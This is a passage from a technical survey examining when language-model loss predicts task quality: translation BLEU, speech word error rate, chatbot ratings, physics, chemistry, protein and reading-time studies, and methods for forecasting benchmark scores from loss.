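This loss is zero once the human translation is at least 1 nat more probable than the candidate. Training with it raised BLEU to 37.79 and perplexity to 775,000. A variant that also compared the candidates with one another reached a BLEU of 37.82 and a perplexity of 268,000. Both versions again had the best BLEU on the test set, where their perplexities were above a million.

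This can happen because the formula contains only the difference between two log-likelihoods, so lowering both by 50 nats does not change its value. Perplexity depends on their absolute level, which this training does not constrain. But the model only re-ranked translations from another system, and writing its own would be hard with such poor predictions. The experiment shows that BLEU can improve without a lower loss, but it doesn't undermine the curves for translation models trained in the ordinary way.

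### Test sets translated in the other direction

The cases so far involve changes to the model or its training. Ghorbani and colleagues used ordinary autoregressive Transformers trained on human data, and found that changing only the test set was enough that lower loss no longer brought better translations.

The power law held only on target-original sets, where the reference was written directly in the target language. In a source-original set, the reference is a translation. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original text, and researchers call its peculiarities "translationese".

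On test sets originally written in the target language, larger models had lower loss and higher BLEU. On those originally written in the source language, loss also kept falling as the models grew, but BLEU began to drop past a certain size. The largest models had lower BLEU than the mid-sized ones throughout training, so overtraining was not the cause.

This may be partly because there was little left to learn. A model 2.5 times larger than the baseline was enough to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 nats on every source-original set, while the target-original sets required one about 11 times larger. Once differences in loss are that small, other differences between models may matter more for BLEU. But this doesn't explain why BLEU should fall. Perhaps the larger models write more natural German and so match the translated reference less closely, but Ghorbani and colleagues did not test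 this.

This result makes loss less useful in practice, because loss predicted BLEU well on the test sets that look less like ordinary use. Someone who needs a German version of an English web page, for example, has a source-original task.

### Pre-training on the wrong languages

With large language models, researchers must also choose the pre-training text. Isik and colleagues studied this choice in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation* (ICLR 2025) by fine-tuning checkpoints of their 3-billion-parameter model, T5-3B, on translation. The pre-training text was English, German, French or Romanian, or a mixture of English and one other language.

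To describe how well the pre-training text suits a task, they defined an alignment score:

alignment = P_s × P_t + 0.7 × P_s + 0.8 × P_t

P_s is the share of the source language in the pre-training text and P_t the share of the target language. For English–French translation, a mixture of half English and half French scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1. English alone scores 0.7, French alone 0.8 and German alone 0.

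With well-aligned text, BLEU rose steadily with the amount of pre-training, and it followed a formula that does not involve loss:

BLEU = [log(A × D^α)]^β

D is the number of pre-training tokens, and A, α and β are fitted constants. Each doubling of D adds the same amount inside the square brackets. When β is below 1, as it was in nearly all the well-aligned cases, each doubling brings a smaller gain than the last. Isik and colleagues fitted the constants to the first four checkpoints and predicted the later ones with small errors. The constants mean little, though. For English–German, α was 9 with the smallest fine-tuning set and about 10 million with the largest, which suggests that very different combinations of constants can produce similar curves.

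The formula sometimes failed when the pre-training text was poorly aligned with the translation task. When a model was pre-trained on English alone and fine-tuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens of English–French translation, its BLEU score rose at first and then wavered or fell as pre-training went on. Its loss on the same translation task kept falling along a smooth power law, so someone watching only the loss would have concluded that more English text was still helping. A smaller model with 770 million parameters showed the same pattern.

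The alignment score does not predict where the formula breaks. Pre-training on German or Romanian has a score of 0 for English–French, and it also broke the formula there. Pre-training on French or Romanian has a score of 0 for English–German but did not break the formula, and neither did pre-training on English alone. The only sign Isik and colleagues found was that the breaks occurred where BLEU was low anyway. They recommend fine-tuning a few early checkpoints and trying to fit the formula to the translation scores. If the scores move up and down, more of the same pre-training text probably won't help.

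When the fine-tuning set is large, pre-training loss can also fall a long way with little effect on the translations. With 21 billion tokens of English–French translation, BLEU hardly depended on the amount of pre-training, and a model with no pre-training did about as well.

### Is BLEU at fault?

One possible objection is that the translations did improve in these cases but their BLEU scores did not reflect it. BLEU's weaknesses are clear in single sentences. If the reference is "the committee approved the new budget late on Monday", the output "the committee rejected the new budget late on Monday" scores 66.1 despite having the opposite meaning, because most of its word sequences match. "Late on Monday the panel passed the new budget" is a good translation but scores 0, because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference. Averaging over a test set reduces the effect of such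 errors, but it may not remove a bias against a whole style of translation.

However, other metrics show the same breaks between loss and score. Ghorbani and colleagues repeated their comparison with BLEURT, the neural network that predicts human ratings, and its scores fell on source-original sets much as BLEU's did. Isik and colleagues found the same fluctuations in ROUGE, another measure of overlapping words, and in COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with both the source and the reference. BLEU's brevity penalty was 1 in all their experiments, so its fluctuations came from word matching.

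This makes it unlikely that the breaks are a quirk of counting word sequences. But all these metrics compare the output with a human reference, so they could share a bias against good translations that are worded differently. Experiments in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025), which trained translation models using scores from different metrics, suggest that this bias is real. Training on CometKiwi, which scores a translation without a reference, raised the models' COMET scores by 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for training on COMET. Wu and colleagues think that a reference-based metric gives high scores to too narrow a range of good translations.

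Human ratings would show whether translation quality followed the loss or the score when the two diverged, but neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Isik and colleagues report any for those models. Lee and colleagues relied on BLEU alone, although a gap of nearly 11 points is hard to attribute to differences in wording.

### Is the decoder at fault?

The other possible cause is the decoding procedure. It makes a search error when it misses the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model can also make an error by assigning a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. If search errors caused the mismatch between loss and BLEU, a more thorough search would remove it.

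For autoregressive models it does the opposite. Stahlberg and Byrne, whose exact search often returned empty translations, found that a beam search with ten candidates missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and that its BLEU was good partly because of these misses. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the same pattern for a Transformer whose BLEU was highest with a beam of 10 and fell with wider beams, as the outputs became too short.

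Much of the trouble comes from length. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so short outputs have an advantage. Stahlberg and Byrne required the exact search to produce translations as long as the human ones, on the roughly half of the test set where they could run the experiment. BLEU was then 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search, so the most probable translations were good once the length was right. This also affects how to interpret the results of Lee and colleagues, who supplied the true length, since autoregressive models handle length badly.

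Search settings might also explain why models with enlarged encoders had higher BLEU at equal loss in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues. All the models used a beam of four and the baseline's length adjustment. Tuning both settings for each model would show how much of the difference remains. Any remaining difference would support pairing a deep encoder with a shallow decoder, as developers who need fast translation commonly do.

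When researchers compute the loss, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens of the human translation. When it translates, however, it continues from its own output, so a wrong prediction can affect everything after it, as Kim and Rush point out. A model could therefore reach a lower loss without translating better. This might have happened in the poorly aligned cases of Isik and colleagues, but their experiments don't isolate this effect.

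Wu and colleagues changed the model's probabilities and left the decoder alone. For each target language, they obtained 16 candidate translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences from GPT-4o-mini and scored them with a version of CometKiwi. They then trained the model to maximize the correlation between its log-likelihoods for the candidates and the quality scores. Like the large-margin loss, a correlation does not depend on the absolute level of the probabilities, so they added the ordinary loss on the best candidate to keep good translations probable.

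The method was tested on Tower, a family of language models specialised for translation. Before this training, beam search with a 7-billion-parameter Tower model did worse than sampling ten translations and keeping the one that CometKiwi rated highest. Afterwards, beam search with five candidates did about as well as keeping the best of 100. Human raters compared 200 English–Chinese translations from before and after the training. They preferred the new version in 106 cases and the old one in 32, and the average rating rose from 4.77 to 5.49 out of 6.

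The same beam search worked much better once the model ranked its candidates well, and loss on a human reference does not directly measure that ranking.

It is unclear whether the ranking improves by itself as models grow and their losses fall. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters generally produced better translations but hardly changed how well a model's probabilities agreed with human judgements. Stahlberg and Byrne, however, found that a larger Transformer gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences, compared with 51.8% for a smaller one. The larger model was also a carefully optimised competition entry, though, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

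## Does loss track quality outside translation?

Speech researchers studied whether loss tracks quality long before translation researchers did. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how difficult a speech recognition task is. Researchers have since compared loss with the quality of transcripts, chatbot replies and predictions about particles, molecules and proteins. Some of these relations are as regular as the BLEU curves, while in some others lower loss goes with worse quality.

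### Speech recognition

In a classical speech recogniser, an acoustic model scores how well a sequence of words fits the sound, and a language model scores how plausible the words are as text. The recogniser outputs the sequence with the best combined score. Researchers usually measure its quality by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

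These studies report perplexity for the language model alone, which has no access to the audio. This perplexity therefore covers only part of the task, unlike a translation model's loss.

In 1998, Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld compared more than thirty language models. Perplexity predicted word error rate very well among n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, as long as their training text came from the same domain as the test. It predicted much less well when they included other kinds of model. In 1999, Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf, in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, proposed a measure that compares the score of the correct word with the highest score that any word gets in the same context. Perplexity leaves out the scores of competing words, although a recogniser makes an error precisely when it outputs one of them.

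Klakow and Peters proposed a formula for the relation in 2002:

word error rate = b × P^a

P is the language model's perplexity, and a and b are fitted constants. Because P is e^L, where L is the loss, Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, write the same law as

word error rate = b × e^(aL)

This has the same form as the exponential for BLEU. The exponent is positive here because a lower word error rate is better.

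Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* gives figures from an experiment that changed only the language model. The word error rate was 7.4% at a perplexity of 110 and 5.1% at a perplexity of 58. For these figures, the law gives a = ln(7.4/5.1)/ln(110/58) = 0.58. Halving the perplexity, which lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, would cut the errors by a third.

Klakow and Peters noted that the constant a shrinks and b grows as the acoustic conditions get harder, so a curve fitted on clear speech does not apply to noisy speech. In experiments by Robertson and colleagues, one recogniser got 1.5% of the words wrong in the most predictable sentences of clearly read audiobooks and 4.4% in the least predictable. For African American speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, the figures were 37.8% and 54.3%. Robertson and colleagues attribute most of this disparity to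 the recognisers' handling of the sounds, which a language model's loss does not measure.

The relation has some theoretical support. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (2025) derives an approximate upper bound on word error rate that rises linearly with the language model's loss. The derivation assumes a perfect acoustic model and a transcript no longer than the correct one. The bound explains why a low loss should keep errors down, but it does not establish the power law.

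### Recognisers that already know some language

Modern speech recognisers are often single neural networks that learn language patterns from their training transcripts. Developers can still add a separate language model, but it may help less. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the power law still holds and found that it needs two exponents, a larger one for good language models and a smaller one for weak ones.

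| Recogniser | Perplexity per token | Exponent a | Fewer errors when perplexity halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, CTC | below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
| | above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
| English audiobooks, encoder-decoder | below 100 | 0.200 | 13% |
| | above 100 | 0.011 | 1% |
| Spanish speech, CTC | below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
| | above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

A CTC recogniser labels each short slice of sound, while an encoder-decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, much as a language model does. Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated the perplexity of the encoder-decoder's internal language model at 110, close to where the encoder-decoder's curve goes flat. An added language model barely helps if it predicts text worse than the recogniser already does, and improving it slightly changes little. When they subtracted the internal model's estimated contribution from the scores, the exponent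 for good language models rose from 0.200 to 0.294.

The Spanish exponents are small, probably for a similar reason. The language models' training text was about 80 times as large as the recogniser's transcripts in English but only about 6 times as large in Spanish, so the Spanish language models had less to add.

Zeineldeen and colleagues also changed perplexity without changing what the language model had learned. They divided its raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 concentrates them on the most likely words. Perplexity ranged from 34 to 135. At 135, the fitted curve would give a word error rate of about 4.8%, but the measured rate was 3.81%, against 3.75% for the unaltered model. They had retuned the language model's weight in the combined score for each temperature, which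 largely undid the change.

The choice of end-of-sentence marker can change a model's perplexity without changing its word error rate. Qwen2-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model, had a perplexity of 355.5 per word on the audiobook text. Treating a line break as the end of a sentence cut this to 167.4, but the word error rate stayed at 4.42%. The larger Qwen2-1.5B had the lowest word error rate, 3.65%, after fine-tuning on audiobook text with the recogniser's own vocabulary.

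### Human ratings of a chatbot

The translation studies compared loss with automatic scores. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compared loss with human judgements of Meena, a chatbot that Google trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations.

Crowd workers decided whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. The score, called SSA, is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones. Specificity matters because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" got 70% for sensibleness but 0% for specificity, for an SSA of 35%.

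Adiwardana and colleagues trained versions of Meena with different numbers of layers, training steps and other settings, and had people rate them in two tests. In the fixed test, every version replied to the same 1,477 conversation openings. In the other, people had 100 open-ended conversations with each version. A linear fit on perplexity explained 94% of the variation in SSA in the fixed test and 93% in the open-ended conversations. Each version is only one data point in each fit, however many of its replies people rated.

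Some versions learned by distillation, which reversed the relation between loss and BLEU in translation. Distillation may not have had this effect here because these versions learned from a teacher model's full probabilities rather than from one chosen output per example.

The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for humans. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lower perplexity might close the gap, though they did not know whether the linear trend would continue. A better decoding procedure and a filter on the replies closed half the gap, raising the score to 79% with no further training to reduce the loss. The choice of decoder had a large effect on the replies. When asked why it liked the ocean, a version of Meena using beam search produced "I don't like the ocean. I love it." and several near-copies. Random sampling followed by picking the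 most probable sample gave varied and detailed answers. Adiwardana and colleagues generated replies in the same way for all the versions they compared, so the strong fit applies to that method.

### Particle physics: lower loss, better detection

Two studies from 2026 tested whether pre-training loss predicts results after fine-tuning on scientific data, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) pre-trained a Transformer on about a billion jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The model learned to classify each jet into one of 210 categories, mostly by the process that produced it, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the correct category. They fitted a scaling law to 136 small models and used it to predict the losses of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the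 fit. All five predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss. The five losses differ by less than 4%, however, so this accuracy is a little less impressive than it sounds.

They then fine-tuned all 141 models on two detection tasks: recognising jets from top quarks, and telling jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. The main score is background rejection, measured with the model set to accept half of the target jets. A rejection of 651 means that the model wrongly accepts one in 651 of the other jets. Models with lower pre-training loss tended to have higher rejection on both tasks. The table gives the five largest models.

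| Parameters | Pre-training loss | Top-quark rejection | Quark/gluon rejection | Top-quark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.786 | 616 | 42.8 | 94.31% |
| 35 million | 0.771 | 606 | 43.0 | 94.30% |
| 67 million | 0.768 | 618 | 43.2 | 94.34% |
| 126 million | 0.763 | 631 | 43.4 | 94.34% |
| 397 million | 0.758 | 651 | 43.5 | 94.33% |

At this end of the range, the usefulness of the loss depends on the score being predicted. Accuracy barely changes, while top-quark rejection, which depends on rare mistakes, rises by about 6%. Uslu and colleagues plotted the relation but did not fit a formula to it. They used each model's best test result during fine-tuning, which somewhat inflates the absolute scores, though they did this for every model.

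### Chemistry: it depends on what lowered the loss

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that pre-training loss did not reliably predict downstream task scores. Their models read molecules as strings of symbols, such as "CCO" for ethanol, and were pre-trained to fill in hidden symbols. The 36 test tasks were to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity, solubility and energy levels.

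Sagawa and Kojima lowered the loss by enlarging the model, adding data, or training a single model for longer. They tested each model by fine-tuning all of it and also with a linear probe, which freezes the model and trains only a simple predictor on top. For each task they computed a rank correlation, which is positive if models with lower loss tended to do better. The counts below come from these correlations.

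| What changed | Models or checkpoints | Tasks with positive correlation, fine-tuning | Tasks with positive correlation, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 | 36 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Amount of data | 5 | 27 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Length of training | 17 | 10 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

(Their text puts the number of negative correlations for the linear probe with longer training at 26, but in the list that number belongs to fine-tuning, and the probe has 22.)

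Loss was a fairly good guide to the effect of model size. The error in predicting solubility fell from 1.61 for the smallest model to 0.54 for the largest. Loss was a poor guide mainly within a single training run, where it kept falling for four passes through the data even though task performance peaked before the end of the first. Some of the negative correlations may reflect little more than noise around a plateau, since a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. But linear-probe results tended to get worse as training went on, which suggests that the model was specialising in filling in symbols.

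The two studies differ in several ways, and neither isolates the cause. The jet models' pretraining task was very close to the final tasks, because its 210 categories already included distinctions involving top quarks, quarks and gluons. Filling in a missing carbon atom is much further from predicting toxicity. The small jet models also never trained on the same jet twice, while the chemical models made repeated passes through their data. Finally, Uslu and colleagues had only two tasks, and a consistent trend is easier to find across two tasks than across 36.

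### Proteins: when the model is too sure

A protein language model can eventually get worse at predicting the effects of mutations as its loss falls. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns to predict them from the rest of the chain. Biologists use such models to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein by comparing the probabilities of the mutated and natural sequences. They assume that evolution has removed harmful variants, so improbable sequences should work badly.

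In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why these predictions get worse beyond a certain model size. The predictions work best when the model gives the natural sequence a moderate probability. Larger models tend to give it a higher probability, and when that probability is extremely high, almost every mutation looks equally bad.

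An invented example shows how this happens at one position in a protein.

| Model | Natural amino acid | Harmless mutation | Harmful mutation | Loss on the natural sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Larger | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

The larger model has almost no loss, but it can no longer tell the harmless mutation from the harmful one.

*ProGen2* (2022), which introduced a family of protein models, had already cautioned that perplexity on held-out proteins measures how well a model captures its training data, not necessarily how well a protein works. Perplexity would measure both if evolution had run long enough for a sequence's frequency to depend only on its fitness, but real databases also reflect common ancestry and which organisms biologists chose to sequence.

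Lower perplexity is still associated with better results on many protein tasks. *One protein is all you need* (2024) cites studies that link it to better predictions of a protein's structure, of which of its parts touch, and, in one case, of fitness. Larger models may also contain useful knowledge that their raw probabilities don't reflect. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, which describes models of up to 46 billion parameters, found that the larger ones improved more with further training on laboratory measurements.

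### Reading times: when the model knows more than the reader

People take longer to read words they did not expect. Psychologists estimate how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it. Average surprisal is the model's loss, so one might expect a model with lower loss to predict reading times better.

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found the opposite in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023). Within the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, larger models had lower perplexity but fitted reading times worse. Predictions based on the larger models underestimated the time people spend on names in particular. A model trained on billions of words can often predict a name that surprises an ordinary reader. In a follow-up study, Oh and Schuler found that the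 fit was best after training on about two billion words or word pieces, which is very little by current standards.

### What the successful cases have in common

No study has varied the possible conditions one at a time across these fields, so any general rule is an inference from a few cases.

Loss seems most informative when the training data resemble the task. Meena learned from conversations and people judged it on conversations, and the jet models learned to classify jets. A close resemblance can't be strictly necessary, since larger chemical models did better even on tasks very unlike filling in symbols, which they were trained to do.

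For loss to track quality, the task score must also depend on the probabilities the model is learning. A good transcript or chat reply is usually something a person would say, so a model that predicts human text better tends to score better. Mutation effects depend on how well a protein works, and reading times depend on what an ordinary reader expects. These can differ from the probabilities in the training data, so as a model learns from that data, its predictions of mutation effects and reading times can improve for a while and then get worse.

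How well loss tracks quality also depends on how the loss was lowered. The regular curves mostly compare similar models, used in the same way, that differ in size or amount of training. Changing the temperature or the end-of-sentence marker changed perplexity a lot but barely affected transcripts, and training a chemical model for longer lowered the loss without improving most predictions.

The physics and chemistry studies give similar practical advice despite their opposite results. Uslu and colleagues warn that anyone with a new task must first check whether pre-training loss predicts its score, and Sagawa and Kojima recommend regularly testing checkpoints on a small set of examples from the task.

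## How is loss converted into a predicted benchmark score?

Developers of large language models forecast scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring) in two steps. They fit two curves to results from small models, one predicting loss from computation and the other predicting score from loss, and extend both to the planned model.

Studies differ in which loss they convert into a benchmark score. Some use the loss on general text, which developers already monitor during training. Others use task loss, which requires a separate measurement on each benchmark. Several of the best-known successful predictions depend on task loss.

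### The procedure, with invented numbers

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^23 arithmetic operations and wants to forecast the model's accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test, where random guessing gets 25%.

The developer first trains small models with the same design and data mixture as the planned large model. Three of them, trained with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations, together use about 1.1% of the large model's training computation. The developer measures their loss on held-out web text and their accuracy on the test.

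| Operations | Loss (nats per token) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.000 | 29.3% |
| 10^20 | 2.700 | 37.6% |
| 10^21 | 2.475 | 49.9% |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 2.180 | 71.4% |

The next step is to fit the curve from computation to loss, L = E + A/C^a, where C is the number of operations, E is the irreducible loss and A/C^a is the reducible part. The loss fell by 0.300 with the first tenfold increase in computation and by 0.225 with the second, so each tenfold increase multiplies the reducible part by 0.75. E must therefore be 1.8, which makes the three reducible parts 1.2, 0.9 and 0.675. Two more tenfold increases leave 0.675 × 0.75² = 0.38, for a predicted loss of 2.18.

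The second curve converts loss into accuracy. A common choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and here the fit gives

accuracy = 25 + 75/(1 + e^(4(L − 2.3)))

At high loss the accuracy stays near 25%, and at low loss it approaches 100%. It is halfway between the two at a loss of 2.3, and the 4 sets the steepness. At a loss of 2.18 the formula gives 71.4%.

Real studies use more models, and many add checkpoints from the middle of training to the second fit. This works if models with equal loss score about equally, regardless of how they reached that loss. The first fit usually requires finished runs, because the loss partway through a run also depends on the training schedule.

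*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses the same two steps to compare ways of cleaning web text without training a full-sized model on each version. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this method assumes the average loss contains everything needed to predict the score, and that the relation between the two has the shape of the chosen curve.

### How an error in the loss reaches the score

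Near the forecast, the invented score curve rises by about 71 points for each nat the loss falls, so an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss moves the predicted accuracy by 1.4 points. At a loss of 3.0, where the curve is almost flat, the same error would move it by only 0.3 points.

Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If chance had raised the third model's loss by 0.01, to 2.485, the same calculation would put the irreducible loss at 1.94 and the large model's loss at 2.22. The error would have grown fourfold, and with the same score curve, the forecast would drop by 3 points to 68.4%.

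With enough small models, the developer can estimate the error by leaving out the largest ones, fitting the curves to the rest and checking the predictions against the models left out. Refitting the curves to many random samples of the data gives another estimate. Suppose these checks suggest an error of 0.04 nats in the loss, which corresponds to 2.8 points of accuracy, and the measured accuracies scatter by 2 points around the score curve. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(2.8² + 2²) = 3.4 points, and the forecast becomes roughly 68% to 75%.

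That range assumes the score curve has the right shape. A straight line through the two best small models would predict 66% for the large one. If the gain over guessing instead grows exponentially as loss falls, the prediction from the same two models is 86%. Even with a sigmoid, the result can depend on the fitting program's starting values, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) points out.

### An exponential for the average of many tasks

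The exponential that Gordon and colleagues fitted to BLEU has a close relative for benchmarks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web-based text. They measured every model's loss on held-out text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and fitted

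Err = ε − k × e^(−gL)

The formula is Err = ε − k × e^(−gL), where Err is the average share of wrong answers over a set of tasks, L is the C4 loss, and ε, k and g are fitted constants. The worst possible error is ε, and the improvement on it, ε − Err, is exponential in loss, as BLEU is.

Such a formula could arise from a task that requires a model to produce a sequence of n tokens exactly. If the model gives each correct token a probability of about 1/P, where P is its perplexity, it succeeds with probability (1/P)^n, which corresponds to the formula with ε = 1, k = 1 and g = n. Gadre and colleagues left all three constants free because an average over varied tasks has no single n.

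Their loss formula allows for models that train on unusually many tokens for their size, which developers often prefer because small models are cheaper to run:

L = E + (a × M^h + b × M^(−h))/C^h

M is the number of training tokens per parameter, and a, b and h are fitted constants. For models trained on the RedPajama collection, the fit was

L = 1.84 + (212 × M^0.136 + 367 × M^(−0.136))/C^0.136

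Err = 0.857 − 2.21 × e^(−0.715L)

A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens has an M of 20 and takes about 5.7 × 10^21 operations to train. With these constants, its predicted loss is about 2.46 and its predicted average error is about 48%. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats would lower the error by about 3 percentage points, so this curve is much less sensitive to loss than the invented sigmoid.

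The actual prediction for this model was within 0.05% of the measured average error, which was partly luck. Predictions for models of the same size trained on the other two collections missed by 0.14% and 2.94%, and the prediction for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens missed by 3.6%.

The average covers 17 tasks, chosen because at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing on them by 10 points. The same method was far less accurate on individual tasks than on the average. The table gives the prediction errors for the three 6.9-billion-parameter models, as percentages of the measured error rate.

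| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so a developer who needs a figure for one benchmark can't assume that its forecast is as accurate as the averaged one.

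The score curve also needed larger models than the loss curve did. Gadre and colleagues predicted loss to within 0.7% from models that took about 100 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, but the score curve took about 1,000 hours, mostly for one model with 1.4 billion parameters. Without that model, the error of the RedPajama forecast jumped from 0.05% to 10.64%. (Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model itself took about 17,000 hours.)

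Each collection of training text also needed its own score curve. Models trained on C4 did best on held-out C4 text, but this advantage did not necessarily carry over to the tasks. The curve can therefore predict the task scores of a larger version of a model, but it can't reliably show which of two models trained on different text will score higher.

### A straight line, and a separate loss for each kind of text

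Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, predicted scores on individual tasks from general loss, using a method they named FLP. They averaged the loss on held-out mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web text, then fitted a straight line from this average to each benchmark score. They used only checkpoints that beat guessing by at least 5 points, because a straight line can't describe the flat stretch where weak models guess.

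The curves were fitted to twelve models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming, their predictions were within 5% of the measured score for a 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

These were short extrapolations. The two target models used only about 5 and 10 times as much computation as the largest small model, and training all twelve small models took more than a fifth as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter one. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the small models did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues instead used checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model to predict the 13-billion-parameter model's score, and their prediction was off by 3.5%.

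The average loss stopped predicting benchmark scores when the training data varied. A model that trains on more code gets better at predicting code and may get worse at predicting English. These changes can cancel out in the average, even though the model's abilities have changed.

A second version, FLP-M, therefore predicts a separate loss for each of the five kinds of text, from the computation used to train on general text and on code. A neural network with only three hidden units then converts the five losses into a score. Chen and colleagues trained the small models on mixtures with 0% to 50% code and predicted the scores of larger models. Most errors were below 10%, but on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, they were 20% to 30%. Scores on that test rose from below 12 to above 28 as models grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, and few of the small models fell in that range.

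Chen and colleagues also used FLP-M to choose training mixtures. It predicted that a model with 1 billion parameters would do best on a reading test if 1% of its training data was code, and best on a science test if 22% was. They trained models on those mixtures, and these models beat the ones trained on the six original mixtures.

However, FLP-M predicted badly when the data mixture was fixed. All five losses then fall together, so separating them adds almost no information and makes the network more likely to fit noise. A single general loss was enough to predict the score of a larger version of the same model, and the separate losses were useful only when the data changed.

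### Forecasts from the loss on correct answers

Meta forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, by first predicting its loss on the task. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta's researchers trained models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted a line relating computation to the loss on the correct answers, adjusted for their length. They then used a sigmoid to convert this loss into accuracy.

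They extended the first line to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Only the first step relied on the small models alone. For the second step they added results from Llama 2, an older family of much larger models, which showed how accuracy behaves at losses the small models had not reached. A developer without such a family would have to guess that part of the curve. When Chen and colleagues tried the method with only their own small models, it predicted badly, and they suggested that the lack of older models was one reason.

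Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested task loss more widely by predicting scores on eight benchmarks for two models from the open OLMo 2 family. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. They made the predictions from a "ladder" of 16 small models, which covers four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the computation used for the two large models combined.

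In the first step, they predicted the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, from the number of parameters and training tokens. In the second, they fitted a sigmoid that converts this loss into accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints. They smoothed the checkpoints' losses and accuracies, dropped the first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to stabilize the fit.

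The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the measured values, and the second of these shows the sigmoid's error when given the model's actual loss. The last two columns are in percentage points of accuracy, and the final one is for a version using the general loss on C4 instead of task loss.

| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Accuracy from actual loss | Accuracy, both steps | Both steps, in points | With C4 loss, in points |
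|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
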